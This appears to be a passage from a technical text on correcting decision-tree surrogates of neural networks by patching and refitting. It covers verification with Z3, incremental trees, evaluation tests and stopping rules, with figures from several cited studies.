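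Combining patches with refits works only if the exceptions are stored separately from the tree, because a refit erases any patches written into the old tree. Rules that the original model implies remain correct for any new tree, and one can drop those that the new tree already obeys. Guessed exceptions need rechecking, since the new tree may be right on some inputs where the exception is wrong.

Audemard and colleagues tested patching and refitting separately, so their results don't show how well the combination works. On the compas dataset, a single refit left only about seven of 254 disagreements, which suggests that combining the two could make many patches unnecessary.

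### A hand-patched Pong tree

In a toy version of *Pong*, Bastani and colleagues refitted the surrogate first and then patched it by hand. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and loses if the ball gets past the paddle. Their network played perfectly in 50 test games. VIPER, the refitting loop that gives more weight to states where mistakes have serious consequences, produced a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

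They then tried to prove that the tree could never lose by showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 time steps. The same argument would then apply from the new position, so the game would never end. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, searched for a starting position from which the ball does not return in time and found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

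Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, and Z3 proved that no counterexamples remained. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked, though that changes the game instead of the tree. Each check took under five seconds.

The second proof was necessary because patching a controller changes the situations it faces next. A safer action moves the paddle to a different place, where the rest of the tree might make a mistake that never came up before.

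The proof covers only losing, not agreement with the network. The network did not lose from the starting position where the surrogate did, so the two must have acted differently at some point. But the new action was only a safer one, and the network might have chosen another. Bastani and colleagues also could not rule out that the network loses from other positions, and a faithful surrogate would have to copy those losses. They left automatic repair to future work.

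### A separate model for the region of error

Writing exceptions by hand is slow when there are many errors. Kauschke and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers*, automated the process for classifiers that nobody can modify. Their method uses newly labelled inputs to train one model to predict where the old classifier is wrong, then trains a second model, the patch, on the inputs in that region. New inputs go to the patch if the first model predicts an error, and to the old classifier otherwise.

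The first model therefore determines which inputs the patch applies to. It has to learn from inputs that the old classifier gets right as well as those it gets wrong, because a model trained only on counterexamples would predict an error everywhere.

Kauschke and Fürnkranz tested patching on changing data, not on surrogates. In one test, the old classifier had learned to read handwritten digits from data with no 3s, 5s, 7s or 9s. When these digits appeared, its accuracy was 59.4%, and patching raised it to 81.9%. The best of three rival methods reached 43.8%. Patching performed best on five of six datasets of this kind.

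However, the competing methods were trained from scratch on only 1,000 examples, while a refit would normally keep the old data. On one task, with digits flipped both horizontally and vertically, patching lost its advantage when the other methods had more data. It scored 74.2% against 45.0% in the short test. In a run of 140,000 images, where the other methods also learned from the earlier data, patching scored 91.4% and the best of the others scored 93.6%.

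The patches in these tests were forests of 100 random trees, which nobody could read. To stay readable in a surrogate, both added models would have to be small trees or short rule lists, which might make them less accurate.

*DeepPatch*, a method for repairing image classifiers, similarly splits inputs between two networks. It retrains the original network on corrupted images, keeps the old version for clean ones, and trains an arbiter to decide which kind each image is. A skewed refit can then do harm only on the inputs that the arbiter sends to it. This approach would make a readable surrogate harder to follow, because people would have to read two trees and an arbiter.

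### Patching now and refitting later

Incremental decision trees, which learn from examples as they arrive, offer a way to refit gradually. The standard kind, the Hoeffding tree, waits until the data clearly favour one question and never reconsiders it. Manapragada, Webb and Salehi (2018), in *Extremely Fast Decision Tree*, introduced a version that adds a question as soon as it is clearly better than none, and replaces it if another later proves better. After $n$ examples, the new question must lead by more than

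$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the range of the score used to compare questions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error.

This requirement would have kept the salary question at the root of the one-question loan tree, where the job question replaced it after a refit with three added applicants. The job question led by only about 0.011 per applicant in Gini impurity, while the formula requires a lead of about 0.06 for 103 applicants and a 5% chance of error. However, with the salary question still at the root, the tree would have continued to get the counterexample wrong.

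On 12 large datasets, the new tree was more accurate than the Hoeffding tree on most and slightly less accurate on three from simulated physics. It rarely took more than twice as long. If the examples come from a fixed distribution, the new tree converges to the one an ordinary learner would build from unlimited data. Counterexamples don't meet this condition, because each search for them depends on the current tree.

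Replacing a question also discards everything below it in the tree. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) notes that decision trees are rarely designed to archive old structure, so anyone maintaining such a surrogate should save earlier versions.

*Fully-Dynamic Decision Trees* (Bressan, Damay and Sozio, 2022) gives a method whose guarantee holds for any sequence of added and deleted examples, including counterexamples from a search. The algorithm counts how many additions and deletions have reached each node since it last built the subtree below. It changes only the answers at the leaves until the count passes a set share of the examples used to build that subtree, then rebuilds the subtree or a somewhat larger one.

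If the share of the data that can change before a rebuild is small enough, every question in the tree stays within a chosen margin of the best available one, measured by how much it reduces Gini impurity. A margin of 0.1 requires a share below 0.8%, so a tree with 1,000 training points would need a complete rebuild after about eight changes. But on the electricity price and poker hand datasets, rebuilding after changes to 10% of the data scored nearly as well as rebuilding after every change, and was orders of magnitude faster. When Bressan and colleagues tuned their method to take about as long as Manapragada and colleagues' tree, their method had a higher F1 score on all ten datasets.

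With a 10% share, people who read the surrogate would see a completely new tree only about once per 100 counterexamples added to 1,000 points, with smaller rebuilds in between. Both kinds of incremental tree still fit whatever data they receive, so neither corrects for skew in that data.

A patched tree can also be simplified without undoing any corrections. Audemard and colleagues suggest alternating patches with a search for a smaller equivalent tree. But finding the smallest one is NP-hard, and so is finding one within any constant factor of the smallest size.

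### Three tests

Judging a correction takes three tests, because no single score is enough: agreement on typical inputs not used in fitting or patching, agreement on earlier counterexamples, and a new search for counterexamples to the corrected surrogate. The table applies these tests to corrections of the pocket example, where the earlier counterexamples are the ones that prompted each correction.

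| Correction | Typical agreement | Earlier counterexamples | Where a fresh search finds errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at 0.11 only | 98% | Right | Rest of the pocket |
| Patch from 0.05 to 0.17 | 90% | Right | Either side of the pocket |
| Skewed refit, threshold 0.10 | 62% | Right | 0.12 to 0.5 |
| Fully reweighted refit, threshold 0.5 | 98% | Wrong | The pocket |
| Patch from 0.10 to 0.12 | 100% | Right | Nowhere |

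The one-point patch corrects its counterexample without lowering agreement on typical inputs, so only the fresh search for counterexamples reveals its flaw. The over-wide patch and the skewed refit also get every earlier counterexample right, but they fail on typical inputs. The reweighted refit passes on typical inputs but fails on earlier counterexamples.

The fresh errors also help show what went wrong. Errors that are close to the old counterexample and share its label suggest that the patch was too narrow, while nearby errors with the opposite label suggest that it was too wide. After a refit, errors far from any earlier counterexample suggest that fitting the added points made the surrogate less accurate on ordinary inputs.

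On typical inputs, it helps to count repairs and new errors separately, because the overall change combines them. For example, the over-wide patch's overall fall of eight percentage points doesn't show that part of the patch was right and only its scope needs changing.

When a new search after the correction finds no disagreements, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the search finds them. If 300 typical inputs chosen at random produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the surrogate agrees with the network on more than 99% of typical inputs. A guided search can find rarer errors but gives no such estimate, so its result is best compared with that of the same search run for the same time before the correction.

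### Fresh and reused test questions

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) measures what happens when the same test questions also guide the corrections. It studies plain-language specifications of what a program does, not surrogate models. Each probe is a question about the program with a reference answer based on its code. A language model answers the question from the specification alone, and a separate call to the model compares that answer with the reference. The specification's fidelity is the share of probes on which the two answers agree. The model then revises the specification using the probes that failed.

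In one experiment, researchers revised specifications for 15 programs in a demonstration credit-card system seven times and scored them on 911 probes held out from every revision. When the same probes guided every revision, the specifications scored an average of 3.7 percentage points higher on those probes than on the held-out ones. When each revision used new probes, the gap was only 0.1 points, even though more than a third of the later probes closely resembled one from the first round.

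Reusing probes made the scores misleading but did not make the specifications worse. Held-out fidelity rose from 58.7% to 90.8% with reused probes and to 88.5% with fresh ones. Repeated attempts at the same failures may have helped, but each version ran only once, so the difference may be chance. This suggests that old counterexamples can still be useful for refitting a surrogate but shouldn't be used to calculate its reported score.

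Erata and colleagues also counted repairs and new errors on 785 held-out probes for 13 of the programs. The first revision repaired 204 failures and broke 24 correct answers. The seventh repaired 19 and broke 21. If $F$ is the current agreement, $\pi$ the share of failures that a revision repairs and $r$ the share of correct answers that it breaks, agreement changes by

$$\pi(1-F)-rF.$$

This is zero when $F=\pi/(\pi+r)$. In the last revision, $\pi$ was 37% and $r$ was 2.9%, so the balance point was 92.9%, close to the actual score of 93.2%. As agreement rises, each revision has fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to break. Repeated refits can level off in the same way. Patches based on rules that the original model implies have $r=0$, so this limit doesn't apply to them, although $\pi$ may be tiny on new inputs.

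Some revisions raised the score for the wrong reason. An expert checked 30 edits and found that five had introduced incorrect claims. In another case, the reference answer was wrong, and the model changed a correct requirement to match it. Testing a surrogate avoids this problem because one can run both the surrogate and the network and compare their outputs directly.

### When to stop

Erata and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of revisions, but they also describe a rule that stops at the first gain smaller than a chosen amount $\delta$. From a starting agreement of $F_0$, this takes at most

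$$\left\lfloor\frac{1-F_0}{\delta}\right\rfloor+1$$

revisions, because agreement can't exceed 1. On the 785 probes, a minimum gain of one percentage point would have stopped the process after the fourth revision, at 91.2%. The next revision gained 1.7 points. Waiting for two small gains in a row would have let it continue to the seventh. With the single threshold in the pocket example, stopping early is better, since repeated refits gain nothing for 18 rounds and then lose 36 points.

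These rules ignore the size of the surrogate, unlike Audemard and colleagues' untested proposal to weigh agreement against tree growth. If each added node counts as a cost $\lambda$, a patch is worth making when

$$\Delta A>\lambda\,\Delta N,$$

where $\Delta A$ is the gain in agreement and $\Delta N$ the number of nodes added. In their experiments with tuned depth, each percentage point of agreement cost about 19 nodes on compas, 960 on bank and 4,400 on biodegradation. Someone willing to add 50 nodes per point would therefore accept the full set of patches on compas but not on the other two. The cost on new inputs is probably higher, because these gains come from the same inputs that triggered the patches.

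Judging one patch at a time can also stop the process too soon. On the bank dataset, the first patch increased the median tree size from 408 nodes to 454, but after the second it fell to 426. Each patch raised agreement by about 0.07 points. Averaging over several patches would give a steadier measure of how many nodes a patch adds.

The final score should come from inputs that were not used to decide when to stop or which version to keep. Suppose 20 surrogates each have a true agreement of 90%, and someone picks the one that scores highest on 300 validation inputs. If their scores varied independently, the winner would score about 93% on those inputs on average.
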